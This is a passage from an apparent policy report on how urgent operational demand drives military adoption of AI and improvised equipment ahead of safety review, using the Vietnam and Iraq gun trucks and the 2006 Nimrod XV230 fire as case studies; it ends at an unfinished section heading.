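# Frontline demand as a driver of AI adoption ahead of safety review

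## What frontline demand and safety review mean

People who face an urgent problem often take up a new tool before anyone has formally checked that it is safe. Armed forces now do this with artificial intelligence (AI), as they did earlier with messaging apps. In Ukraine, soldiers under Russian attack coordinated their fighting over WhatsApp and Telegram, which were easy to use but had not been vetted for combat. The apps encrypted messages but leaked metadata, the record of who contacts whom and when, and an enemy could learn from that or from a captured phone. By September 2024 the Ukrainian government had banned Telegram on state-issued devices, warning that Russian forces could use it to track movements and calibrate missile strikes. Kreps (2025) warns in *AI on the Frontline*, a memo for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, that the pattern could repeat if units use public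 AI services.

Waiting for approval can also lead to deaths. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study of how the US military approves software, quotes a former intelligence officer who blamed software for the deaths of "a bunch of civilians". Fixes for known problems were waiting for security approval at the time. This is one person's account, with no date or place, and Carroll concludes only that the deaths may have been preventable.

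In this report, an operator is the person or unit that uses a system in the field, as opposed to those who buy, build or test it. Frontline demand is pressure from operators to get a tool now, shown in requests, purchases, improvisation and heavy use. Safety review means the formal checks a system must pass before use: testing, safety certification, security authorization and, for weapons, legal review.

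### Whose demand it is

Leaders and vendors also want operators to have new tools, and both tend to argue on the operators' behalf. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) offers many examples. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January, Secretary Pete Hegseth orders every part of the department to open up its data for use by AI. Separately, he wants "warfighters" and developers to have the full benefit of the country's AI computing power and latest innovations. Carroll quotes him counting barriers in testing and security authorization as "operational risks". These orders to adopt AI may meet a real need in the field, but they are not evidence that the need exists.

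Vendors have a plainer interest because they profit from these technologies. According to the Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI*, industry leaders are also taking a larger part in policy on how the military buys, tests and oversees them. A company in that position can influence both the demand for its product and the review of it.

Three kinds of evidence help to tell these apart: who asked first, who paid, and what happened when someone refused the tool. Dates, which show who asked first, are usually the easiest to find. An urgent-needs request is a formal request for equipment to prevent deaths or mission failure. If a deployed unit files one before any headquarters has ordered the tool and before any vendor has shown it, that is strong evidence of frontline demand. The same request a month after a vendor's demonstration is weaker evidence, but it still counts, since soldiers can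 hardly ask for something they have never heard of.

Demand is harder to fake when a unit spends its own budget or soldiers give up off-duty hours, because they sacrifice something to have the tool. Central funding and free trials reflect what headquarters and the vendor want, respectively. The best evidence is probably how operators respond to a refusal. Those who need a tool ask again, work around the refusal or build a substitute. The demand came from leaders if the tool falls out of use without complaint once an order lapses, and from the vendor if the protests come mainly from the company. Usage figures also need care, because soldiers will log in when their commander tells them to, whether or not they want the tool.

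Even real frontline demand is poor evidence that a tool is safe. Carroll points out that people in a unit suffer far more often from slow networks and failing software than from targeted cyberattacks, so they see security measures that slow a system down as a burden to minimize. That view is reasonable given their daily work, but it leaves out rare dangers and dangers to other people, which formal checks largely exist to catch.

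### The ordinary checks

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the US Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes two main forms of testing. Contractors and government testers carry out developmental testing to find design faults before initial production or deployment. The government runs operational testing later, before full-rate production. *Title 10—Armed Forces* of the U.S. Code defines it as a field test under "realistic combat conditions" to find out whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users".

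The safety of an AI system depends a good deal on its typical user. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians. As Kreps retells it, investigators found that the ship's Aegis combat system had performed as designed and that the operators had misread ambiguous signals under stress. A test of the machine alone would have missed that problem, and it would also miss automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For systems that act by themselves, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats the removal of the human operator as a new problem for testers.

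Each military service has its own test organizations. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which sits above them, is the Pentagon's main independent tester. By law, the director is independent of the officials who buy and deliver weapons and may take views directly to the secretary of defense without anyone else's approval. For major programs, federal law also bars the contractor's employees from conducting the operational test, unless they would run or maintain the system in combat.

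This office has shrunk since May 2025, when the secretary ordered it to drop any function the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorized civilian positions that May, 30 in June and 45 the following January. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Staff who assess individual programs told GAO that the cuts raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. Coverage is thinnest among programs on the "middle tier" of acquisition, a shortened route for fielding new equipment. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such programs in February 2026.

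A safety release is narrower. It is the US Army's permission for soldiers to handle equipment that the Army has not yet fielded, and it is meant to keep that equipment from injuring them. At the Army Test and Evaluation Command (ATEC), a test manager prepares the release and the commander signs it. ATEC's *Safety Verification*, a page that quotes Army rules from the 2000s, describes the procedure. The office responsible for the system describes the system, its hazards, its users, their training, and the expected weather and terrain. ATEC then decides whether it must run its own tests before signing. The release describes the hazards and sets operating limits. It covers one event and expires when the event ends. If the unit will keep the equipment, ATEC instead issues a safety confirmation, which also supports materiel release, the Army's decision that a system is safe, suitable and supportable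 enough to issue to soldiers.

Most of the hazards ATEC gives as examples are physical, such as noise, radiation, electric shock, excessive weight, and moving parts. A program that ranks targets has none of these. Its safety paperwork could be complete without showing whether the rankings are any good. ATEC is now shortening its Safety Release process to get systems to soldiers faster, according to the U.S. Army's *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation*.

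Software needs an authorization to operate before it may run on a military network. *Authorization to operate*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines this as a senior official's decision to let a system run and "to explicitly accept the risk". The process is meant to catch weaknesses that would let an adversary steal data, alter it or shut the system down. In Carroll's account, the program first classifies the sensitivity of its data, then selects security controls from a catalog of more than 1,000, of which several hundred usually apply. The program implements and documents the controls, an assessor checks them, and the file joins the queue of an authorizing official, often a general or a civilian of similar rank. Contractors may do the assessment, but only a government official may accept the risk. The authorization lasts at most three years. It is also tied to a mission,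 so the same software needs a new one if a different group uses it for another purpose.

Authorizing officials are held accountable for breaches, but no mechanism holds them accountable for delays. Carroll found no government figures on how long approvals take, but cites a cybersecurity firm's survey of 20 projects in which they took up to 36 months. Approval doesn't guarantee much either, because assessors rarely understand both the software and the mission, especially when AI is involved, and may end up checking paperwork. The Pentagon has announced a replacement for the framework behind these authorizations. MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* describes the new framework as built on automation and continuous monitoring. Writing in August 2026, Carroll still considered authorization a major obstacle.

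A legal review is an assessment of whether an army may lawfully use a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A reviewer can therefore approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that tells soldiers from civilians reliably at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, and much less reliably otherwise. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist that reflects those limits. The guide in *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), extends the duty to weapons modified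 after they have passed review and to weapons bought off the shelf, whose buyers may not simply take the vendor's word that they are lawful.

The treaty doesn't specify who conducts the review, so it can be a standing committee, a single official or even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser. Buchan doubts that a commander could review a complex AI system, because they would lack technical knowledge and experts to ask. So the person with the urgent need may have the authority to review the tool but no practical way to do it well.

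More than 170 states have joined the protocol, yet Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out reviews. The United States has not joined. It reviews weapons under its own policy, which covers only weapons and weapon systems and leaves out the wider class of "means" of warfare. That omission seriously limits the review of AI. Buchan argues that Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which suggest people and buildings to strike, are means of warfare and need review even though humans make the final decision. Under the US practice, such a targeting aid would need review only if it formed an integral part of a weapon. In any country, a review covers the normal or expected use of a weapon, so a unit that improvises a new use may go beyond what the lawyers approved.

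### Four routes into military use

Kreps groups the ways AI reaches military users into four categories. One is sanctioned programs, in which senior leaders sponsor and pay for a tool. Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began by detecting objects automatically in video, went from training its algorithms to live use in under a year. Sanctioned programs can therefore be quick. Many use rapid fielding, a set of official procedures for putting equipment into use faster than normal acquisition allows.

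AI tools also reach operators through military exercises. At Talisman Sabre in 2025, allied forces tried ConductorOS, a decision-support tool from BigBear.ai that combines data from many sensors. Exercises give developers quick feedback from real operators, but Kreps cautions that an exercise without an enemy's jamming and deception can make a tool look readier than it is.

In "shadow" use, units adapt commercial or open-source tools without formal acquisition, for instance by drafting intelligence summaries with a language model. This is a form of bottom-up innovation, change that starts in field units and spreads sideways or upwards. Kreps's main example is a US soldier who, during exercises in the Pacific, paired a reconnaissance drone with a drone flown by live camera view to improve targeting, without any directive or training. The example is awkward because the soldier invented a tactic,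 and Kreps mentions no AI in it. The commercial GPS receivers that soldiers took up informally in the 1990s are a better fit. Kreps wants commanders to offer secure, approved tools for common tasks and units to report any remaining shadow use. That advice treats shadow use as a sign of unmet demand, which seems right.

Software updated in theater is official but changes quickly. Ukraine's Delta, which combines drone, satellite and sensor data, started as a top-down program with NATO sponsorship and defense ministry backing. During the war, its developers updated the live system while units were fighting, making changes in days when such work had previously taken months.

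This route strains the ordinary checks because there is no agreement on when an updated system counts as a new one. Buchan would require a fresh legal review only after a material change, such as turning software that defends a network into software that attacks the enemy's. Australia and some scholars favor review throughout a system's life. Carroll describes the same problem in network security, where a program manager must resubmit "significant" changes but has no precise definition of the word. The manager can either push the update and ask forgiveness later or leave operators for months without a fix they need.

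None of the routes to adoption shows who wanted the tool. A sanctioned program may be a response to a unit's request, and Delta's updates improved something headquarters had started.

### Five questions for every case

The same questions apply to an armored truck and to a targeting program.

1. Who asked for it? The dates, the money and the response to refusal show whether the demand came from operators or from others on their behalf.

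2. What did they skip? A waiver, which is permission to skip a required check, leaves a record and usually a name. Shadow use may leave neither. Concurrent testing, the testing of a system already in production and use, postpones a check without dropping it.

3. Who bore the risk? A soldier who trusts an untested vest risks his own life. With an untested targeting aid the risk falls mostly on other people, who had no say in the choice.

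4. How did faults come to light? A tester may find them, or operators may complain. Sometimes it takes an accident. A post-fielding assessment, a check made after a system is in use of whether it works and what harm it does, depends on records. Kreps would have every AI recommendation carry its time, model version and supporting evidence, and notes that shadow tools will not produce them.

5. Who could stop its use? An authorizing official can refuse to sign. The test director can warn the secretary, who decides. A commander can withdraw a tool from a unit, provided the commander knows that the unit has it.

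## Gun trucks in Vietnam and Iraq: equipment that soldiers built themselves

A gun truck is a cargo truck that soldiers have fitted with armor and machine guns to defend a supply convoy. US truck units built them in Vietnam from 1967 and again in Iraq from 2003. Both times the enemy had begun to attack convoys that had almost no protection, and the Army had nothing ready to issue.

### Vietnam, 1967

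The Army's 8th Transportation Group hauled supplies along Route 19, from the coast at Qui Nhon to Pleiku, 110 miles inland. *Convoy Ambush Case Studies* (Killblane, 2006) tells the group's story largely from interviews with veterans. On 2 September 1967 a North Vietnamese company ambushed a returning convoy of 90 trucks escorted by only two jeeps. In ten minutes the attackers destroyed or damaged 30 vehicles, killed seven men and wounded 17. The drivers' standing instructions, which few of them knew, were to halt in the road and return fire, but the attackers wanted the convoy to halt.

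Within weeks the truck companies had turned some of their 2½-ton administrative trucks into gun trucks. A typical crew had a driver, a leader with a grenade launcher, and two machine gunners standing in a steel box on the truck bed. Officers were more involved than the phrase "soldier-built" suggests. One lieutenant colonel had proposed gun trucks that summer, and another had put sandbag shelters on two trucks, though neither was in the ambushed convoy. Steel plating ordered over the summer arrived just after the attack. Battalion commanders then ordered the conversions, company commanders picked the crews, and the crews worked out the designs. This was still frontline demand, because the officers who gave the orders led the units that used the trucks.

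The gun trucks faced their first ambush on 24 November, when six of them were escorting 58 cargo trucks. The attackers damaged 14 trucks, including four gun trucks, killed two Americans and wounded 17, but lost 41 of their own. The crews soon replaced their light machine guns with heavier .50-caliber ones, because the lighter rounds did not penetrate well enough. They later gave up a borrowed four-barreled gun, which needed a crew of six. When the attackers began pulling strings of mines across the road, the gunners learned to set the mines off with machine-gun fire. In an ambush on 4 December, the gun trucks stopped to fight instead of driving through, and one American died.

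Gun trucks were only part of the reason for the lighter losses. In the same months the Army also spaced trucks 100 meters apart, cleared the jungle back from the road, closed the route earlier in the day and posted tanks at checkpoints.

### Iraq, from 2003

US planners did not expect a long stay in Iraq. Government Executive (2005) reports that the Army had only 235 armored Humvees there in the first months, while most of its 111,000 Humvees had canvas tops and plastic windows. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *The Performance of the Department of Defense Acquisition Process* (2005), the record of an April 2004 hearing, a roadside bomb killed a US soldier in May 2003, and by mid-June the Army could see a pattern. The same record describes how soldiers went to Iraqi machine shops for doors of quarter-inch mild steel, and reports that the 4th Infantry Division was still driving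 gun trucks with double plywood walls in early 2004.

By October 2004 the 7th Transportation Battalion had its own armor shop at a base in Iraq. Stars and Stripes' *Skunk Werks armor shop helps soldiers through better protection for US vehicles* (2004) describes the shop's two workers, truck drivers from the New Hampshire National Guard who were welders in civilian life. They had attached more than $80,000 worth of Armox, a hard ballistic steel, to the battalion's vehicles that year. The battalion had lost eight soldiers to convoy attacks in the same period. The Army had supplied no armor kits for the battalion's trucks, and the battalion's maintenance officer said they were "not going to wait for them."

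The evidence of frontline demand is strong. Soldiers were adding steel to their vehicles before the Army set its first formal requirement for armor kits in November 2003. One battalion reassigned two drivers to do the welding. When a Missouri company and a funeral home donated steel and labor for 72 vehicles, military officials turned them down, then relented. The 428th Transportation Company took the steel to Iraq and built more armor there.

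### How the designs spread

Scholars of military innovation long had little to say about changes like these. In a 2006 review, Adam Grissom sorted their theories into four schools, all of which attributed change mainly to civilian leaders or senior officers. Barry Posen, for example, argued that armies change when civilian leaders who fear a foreign threat intervene, with help from maverick officers. Stephen Rosen argued that senior officers bring about change in peacetime by creating new career paths for younger officers who will practice a new way of fighting. Grissom pointed to cases that fit neither account. German units in the Spanish Civil War used an 88 mm anti-aircraft gun against tanks, and later German forces made it a famous anti-tank weapon, although an army review in 1937 had specifically rejected it for that role. Grissom argued that such cases suggested innovation from field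 units mattered, but that nobody had properly explained how it worked.

Robert Foley drew one explanation from the German army of 1916–1918. Units shared reports on what they had learned in battle, and other units changed how they fought without waiting for new doctrine from headquarters. Foley called this horizontal innovation. The lessons depend on what units share. Units can describe what went wrong in a battle report, but a unit that only copies its neighbor's armored door doesn't learn about the door's problems. Ukrainian drone units later shared designs with each other in a similar way.

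Defenders of the top-down view can fairly reply that field units can invent things, but headquarters controls the money, training and careers that make a change last. The gun truck seems to support this, since the Army kept almost none after Vietnam. In *Military Police Convoy Security*, an article in an Army bulletin, Christianson finds a "startling resemblance" between convoy operations in Vietnam and those in Iraq and Afghanistan. In Iraq, as in Vietnam, there were too few military police to escort the convoys, so transport units improvised again. Army guidance had kept some advice on hardening trucks with sandbags and other materials, but it did not provide a stock of armor.

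Nina Kollars compared the gun trucks of the two wars and took a position between these views. She argues that soldiers build networks to solve problems on the battlefield, and that how ideas, materials and skills move through a network may affect whether the larger organization formally adopts the result. On this account, a good design can be lost because the people who know about it have no connection to anyone who could make it standard. In later work, Kollars notes that in peacetime there is no active enemy to adapt to, and innovation seems to become mostly top-down.

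The details of the two wars fit her argument reasonably well. In Killblane's account, the work in Vietnam centered on one transportation group and one road, and a local artillery unit lent guns and trained crews. The network in Iraq was much wider. It included Iraqi machinists, the Missouri donors, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory that designed gun-truck kits of steel and ballistic fiberglass. It also included Duncan Hunter, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, who had seen the plywood trucks himself. By March 2004, commanders in the region were asking for 800 gun-truck kits.

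But two cases aren't enough to show that the network made the difference. Roadside bombs became the leading killer of US troops in Iraq, and the shortage of armor caused a scandal at home, so the Army might have bought armor regardless of the soldiers' connections. The Army also adopted the soldiers' goal more than their designs. Its engineers developed their own kits, most of which protected ordinary vehicles rather than gun trucks.

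### What the crews could test

The nearest thing to a safety review at the 7th Transportation Battalion was a test by a bomb-disposal team. The maintenance officer told Stars and Stripes that he had such teams shoot at the armor rather than take anyone's word that it worked. Armox stopped bullets but could crack under a bomb blast. In the summer of 2004, two sailors who had worked on armored ship hulls suggested adding a layer of softer steel, with rubber between the two metals. The bomb-disposal team tested the combination against small arms and explosives, and the shop then used it to build gunners' boxes for most of the battalion's gun trucks.

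This informal process had strengths. People who had not built the armor attacked it, and the builders changed the design within months. Damaged vehicles also provided evidence. In April 2004 a Humvee with an Armox box ran over a mine, and the soldiers inside the box survived. The shop then put the same box on another vehicle. This saved material, but a blast can weaken hard steel in ways that a welder may not see.

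Users' experience could mislead them even about whether armor saved lives. One wounded soldier told visiting congressmen that he would have died without the door he had hung on his Humvee the day before. But at the 2004 hearing Michael Wynne, the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, said some soldiers had gone out with homemade armor of soft steel that was "more deadly than if they had done nothing". He gave no figures. Both men could be right about different attacks, since a plate may stop a small fragment but break up under a larger one and add fragments of its own. A unit that sees a handful of attacks cannot easily tell which happens more often, and its evidence lacks the accounts of soldiers killed by a bad plate.

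### What the crews could hardly see

The effects of added weight are even harder for a driver to judge. Armor high on a truck makes it easier to roll over, and any extra load lengthens stopping distances and wears out brakes and suspension. These problems may appear only after thousands of miles or in one hard swerve, and even then the cause may be unclear. According to Killblane, in the ambush of 24 November 1967 a rocket hit the cab of a gun truck and wounded the driver. The truck ran off the road, hit a ditch and flipped, crushing a gunner, Robert Sas. The weight of the armor may have helped turn it over, or any truck might have flipped in that ditch.

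Figures on rollovers and brake failures in soldier-armored trucks are hard to find. The best-documented failure involves 400 Humvees that the Army itself quickly armored for Bosnia in the mid-1990s. Lieutenant General Joseph Yakovac, a senior Army acquisition officer, told the House Armed Services Committee that nobody had thought enough about how the armor would affect reliability and maintenance, and that the vehicles were "miserable failures". He mentioned no accidents, so his account is evidence of mechanical trouble but only weak evidence about rollovers. It does show that the danger of adding armor was real and that the Army knew of it before Iraq.

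The homemade doors posed the same danger. Yakovac said most of the Humvees in Iraq could not carry much extra weight. The factory-armored model had a stronger suspension, brakes and engine for its load, but an ordinary Humvee with steel bolted on did not. Weight was also a problem for the purpose-built armored vehicles that the Pentagon bought later in the war.

### When the official armor came

According to Yakovac, Army engineers had shot at their new Humvee armor kit by the end of September 2003 and, with Bosnia in mind, had driven vehicles fitted with it long enough to check that the armor would not make them a burden to maintain. Hunter dated the ballistic tests later, from October to December. By either account, they came months after the bombings began. By 20 April 2004 the Army had installed 3,863 of the 6,900 Humvee kits it then required.

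Truck crews waited longer for armor. GAO's *Defense Logistics* (2006) found that the Army first set a requirement for 3,780 truck kits in November 2003 and did not finish installing that number until May 2005, by which time the requirement had grown substantially. *Trucks Still Thin-Skinned* (2004), a blog post quoting the Associated Press, reports that in December 2004 just over 1,100 of the more than 9,100 heavy trucks in the region had upgraded protection.

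Better preparation would have saved far more time than skipping the road tests. GAO does not list testing among the main causes of delay. The Army had approved similar requirements for truck armor in 1996 but had not fully acted on them. It ordered kits in batches smaller than the total it needed, partly because funding came late, and manufacturers ran short of steel and door handles. In a separate report on the Marine Corps, GAO found that the Marines and the Army had failed to coordinate, and that the Marines began looking for truck armor two months after the Army did.

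Testing did cause one delay, which is hard to defend. In February 2004 congressional staff learned of armor steel left over from production of the Stryker combat vehicle, enough for perhaps 60 gun trucks. Hunter told the House Armed Services Committee that an Army general stopped the cutting so that the steel could be tested again, although the Army had been testing it for about ten years. The steel passed again, but after about three months only one kit was finished, and Yakovac could not explain why.

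Hunter was impatient with both the road tests and the repeat test of the Stryker steel. His complaint about the road tests was weaker, because they looked for a fault that had already ruined 400 vehicles and that soldiers in Iraq would have struggled to detect. The steel test looked for a fault that a bomb-disposal team could have found in an afternoon. Hunter wanted hard steel doors sent at once, while the engineers finished the kits, which made sense because soldiers were already driving behind something worse. Yakovac wanted a short test even for stopgaps, so that the Army could tell soldiers what the armor would not stop and spare them "a false sense of security".

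### Did the gun trucks do more harm than good?

Kendrick Kuo's 2022 article *Dangerous Changes* challenges the assumption that innovation makes armed forces more effective, focusing mainly on changes made before a war. Kuo argues that a service with growing commitments and shrinking resources is tempted to gamble on a new capability, cutting older ones to fund it before anyone knows whether it works. War then exposes the resulting weakness. His main example is the British Army, whose gamble on tanks between the world wars contributed to its poor performance in North Africa.

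This argument mostly does not apply to the gun trucks. Each one took a truck, its guns and several soldiers away from other work, which was a real burden on a short-handed company. But the companies went on hauling cargo as before, and they could drop a weapon that took too many men, as they did with the four-barreled gun. The crews also rode behind their own armor, so they had good reason to care whether it worked, although a truck that could not stop in time also endangered other people on the road.

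Kuo's broader warning applies better to the armor itself. The Bosnia Humvees show that added protection can leave a unit with worse vehicles, and if Wynne was right about soft steel, some homemade doors led to deaths. Research on innovation has tended to miss such cases because, as Grissom pointed out, scholars in practice counted a change as an innovation only if it made forces more effective. A door that made a Humvee more dangerous would not have counted, even if many units copied it.

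## The Nimrod aircraft: an urgent wartime modification and a fatal fire 24 years later

The US Army kept almost none of its gun trucks after Vietnam, so whatever faults they had mostly ended with the war, but Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) kept one of its wartime modifications for decades. During the Falklands War of 1982, engineers hurriedly adapted the Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, to take on fuel in flight. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after refueling, and all 14 people aboard died.

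The defence secretary appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he traced the fire to three design flaws, including one in the refueling system. He also found that a safety review, completed 18 months before the fire, should have caught the danger.

### Seventeen days in April 1982

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, about 8,000 miles from Britain, on 2 April 1982. The timeline in the Avro Heritage Museum's *Falklands Crisis 1982 (1)* begins on 13 April, when the Ministry of Defence asked how quickly engineers could "install and prove" a refueling system in the Nimrod. An aircraft fitted with the refueling probe flew on 27 April to check its handling, with a co-pilot from Boscombe Down, the government's aircraft-testing center. Hook-ups with a tanker followed the next day, while engineers tested fuel flow in another Nimrod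 on the ground. The system had clearance by 30 April. *Air-to-air refuelling in the Falklands War* (Brice, 2022) dates the first test flight to 30 April and describes the use of scavenged parts.

According to an RAF history on the Old Cranwellians site, experts had previously said that fitting the system this way was not feasible. The RAF also improvised tankers from some Hercules transport aircraft, using pumps and tanks from the museum at its refueling school.

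This demand came from headquarters. The ministry asked the engineers, and an archive entry in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands* (1982) lists a paper on Nimrod refueling that went to the Chiefs of Staff Committee, the country's most senior officers. The need was real because the islands were so far away, but the evidence that operators themselves pushed for the change is much weaker than it is for the gun trucks.

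The engineers did test their work, and a pilot from outside the company took part. A few days of trials can show that an aircraft still handles well and that fuel flows through the new pipes, but they are less likely to show where the fuel goes when a tank overflows or what happens after years of wear. Relying on such short trials was probably a reasonable risk in April 1982, but the war ended in June and the refueling system stayed on the aircraft.

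### How the fire started

Nimrod crews could shut down an engine in flight and restart it with hot air from another. The air traveled through a pipe called the cross-feed duct, according to the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) account of the accident. The manufacturer, Hawker Siddeley, fitted the duct in about 1969. It ran through the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment that also held fuel pipes.

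BBC News reported that this should not have been a problem while the duct was used only to start engines. But in about 1979 British Aerospace added a cooling pack for the aircraft's new electronics, and the pack ran on hot air from the same duct. The bay could now contain a pipe at about 400°C for long stretches of a flight.

Haddon-Cave considered it most likely that fuel overflowed while XV230 was refueling from a tanker, collected in the dry bay, and ignited on the hot pipework, probably at an insulating cover on the cooling pack's pipe. The crew tried to reach Kandahar airfield. According to FlightGlobal's report on the RAF Board of Inquiry, the crew did not realize at first how serious the fire was, because the aircraft lacked enough equipment to alert them.

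The evidence for what ignited the fire is stronger than the evidence for where the fuel came from. In the executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave had "no doubt" that the hot duct ignited the fire. He ranked an overflow during refueling as the most likely source of the fuel, followed by a leak from a coupling in the fuel pipes. He thought it much less likely that the duct had failed and damaged a coupling. Investigators had photographs and recording equipment to work from, but enemy forces cut short their time at the site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. The coroner reached a different conclusion about the fuel, which Haddon-Cave rejected as contrary to the evidence.

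Haddon-Cave wrote that flaws from three stages of design, in about 1969, 1979 and 1989, played "a crucial part", but he did not assign each a percentage of the blame. Every explanation of the accident requires the hot duct, while only the most likely one requires the refueling system. So the refueling modification probably supplied the fuel, but the two earlier flaws, both from ordinary peacetime design work, supplied the heat.

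The third flaw dates from 1989, when British Aerospace fitted the refueling system permanently. Haddon-Cave's list does not include the rushed work of 1982. The permanent system may have inherited some of its layout from the emergency one, but the company and the ministry had seven years after the war to consider where overflowing fuel would go.

### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The Military Aviation Authority's *Regulatory Article 1205*, a current British rule, requires the argument to connect claims to evidence. For the Nimrod, one claim might have been that fuel could not catch fire in the dry bay. The argument would have been that fuel never reached the hot duct, and the evidence would have included drawings, inspections, and records of leaks. This structure lets a reader see which step is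 weak, and in this example the leak records might have been enough to refute the argument.

Rules introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every British military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had already begun in April 2001. It lasted until March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review's figures, quoted by Pennington in *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team, which managed the aircraft in service, did the third. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, acted as independent adviser.

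Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and at handover meetings in 2004 it deliberately did not disclose how many remained. One of these hazards was H73, the risk of fire from the cross-feed duct. The project team had assigned a relatively junior person to manage the work and did not read the company's reports carefully. It later rated H73 "tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

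Each of the three organizations that could have caught the mistake relied on another to have done the thinking. An independent tester offers little protection if nobody requires it to examine anything, and here its signature probably made matters worse by reassuring the project team.

### Thirty years of safe flying

Haddon-Cave attributed this carelessness to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case then became a matter of completing the paperwork.

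A long safety record has some value, but it is poor evidence about rare accidents. If a fault destroys one aircraft in the fleet every 20 years on average, the fleet still has a better than one-in-three chance of going any given 20 years without a loss. The Nimrod also kept changing during the period its record covered. It had flown with the cooling pack for less than 30 years, and with the refueling system for even less time.

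In November 2004, before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call" because it showed that the pipework was less sound than people assumed.

In a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), Haddon-Cave described a culture of "paper safety" in which long, obscure documents replaced thought. His complaints included routine outsourcing to industry and a lack of "vital operator input". Nimrod crews and mechanics knew how the aircraft behaved after decades of changes, but the people writing its safety case made too little use of that knowledge. This failure is easy to overlook because operators can seem like the people most likely to push safety review aside.

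ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, lists similar faults in its June 2026 guide to safety cases, including an underlying assumption of safety and too little attention to the combined effect of several modifications. The second fault closely fits the Nimrod. Someone checking only the refueling system might reasonably have accepted a small overflow, and someone checking only the cooling pack might have accepted a hot pipe in a dry bay.

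### The people who warned, and the pressure on those who didn't listen

An RAF airworthiness team raised concerns in 1998. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* quotes the team's report on low staffing, declining experience and the attempt to do as much as before with an old fleet and fewer people. Notes of a meeting that September describe the report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". When Haddon-Cave visited the Nimrod base at Kinloss ten years later, ordinary personnel raised much the same concerns as the team had.

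In the years between, the ministry told its logistics organization to cut costs by 20% in five years. It abolished the post of RAF chief engineer and the inspectorate that had produced the 1998 report. The project team's leader told the review that he felt "abandoned" after a tier of supervision above him disappeared. Meanwhile, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased demand for the Nimrod, and delays to a replacement aircraft kept the old ones flying. Without those delays, XV230 would probably have been out of service by September 2006.

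Operational demand weakened safety review here, mostly by using up the time and attention of the people responsible for it, though nobody at the front asked them to skip the safety case.

*The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a campaigner's critique, disputes this history. It argues that failures of airworthiness management began before 1998, and that Haddon-Cave ignored audits and senior officials' evidence showing this. It also argues that the project team had to commission a safety case only because earlier teams had not kept one up to date, as they should have. The critique is openly hostile to the review, but its point about timing is plausible. All three design flaws were in place by about 1989, so the cuts can explain only why nobody found them after 1998.

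### The Military Aviation Authority

Haddon-Cave recommended an independent authority for military airworthiness. The government announced one in December 2009 (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009), and the Military Aviation Authority began work in April 2010. It writes the safety rules for military flying and checks whether people follow them.

Under those rules, every type of military aircraft needs a release to service, a document that sets out its permitted configurations and operating limits. The limits apply in war as well as in training. The July 2025 draft revision in the Military Aviation Authority's *NPA 25 17* describes them as definitive "in all conditions".

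The authority is separate from the teams that buy and support aircraft. This addresses a central weakness in the Nimrod case, where the project team had to deliver savings and also decided whether a fire hazard was tolerable. The separation is limited because the authority is still part of the Ministry of Defence and project teams still produce much of the evidence it sees. If it accepted their documents without reading them, it would repeat QinetiQ's mistake.

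There is little evidence on how well the authority works. In a 2013 speech, *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave said it was well on the way to becoming a world-class organization, but he had proposed it himself and it was only three years old. He also said the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. His proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that people would not start by assuming a system was safe, did not last, and the official term is still "safety case".

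In September 2022, the Military Aviation Authority's *Transitional Arrangements of the RA 1200 Series* (2022) removed the requirement for an independent party to check each aircraft's current safety case every year. This could be a sensible cut in the kind of paperwork Haddon-Cave disliked, but it also removes a regular chance for an outsider to notice that an aircraft has changed. Which effect is larger depends on how carefully those outsiders were reading the safety cases, and the Nimrod's independent adviser had not read the one for that aircraft.

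### When temporary equipment stays

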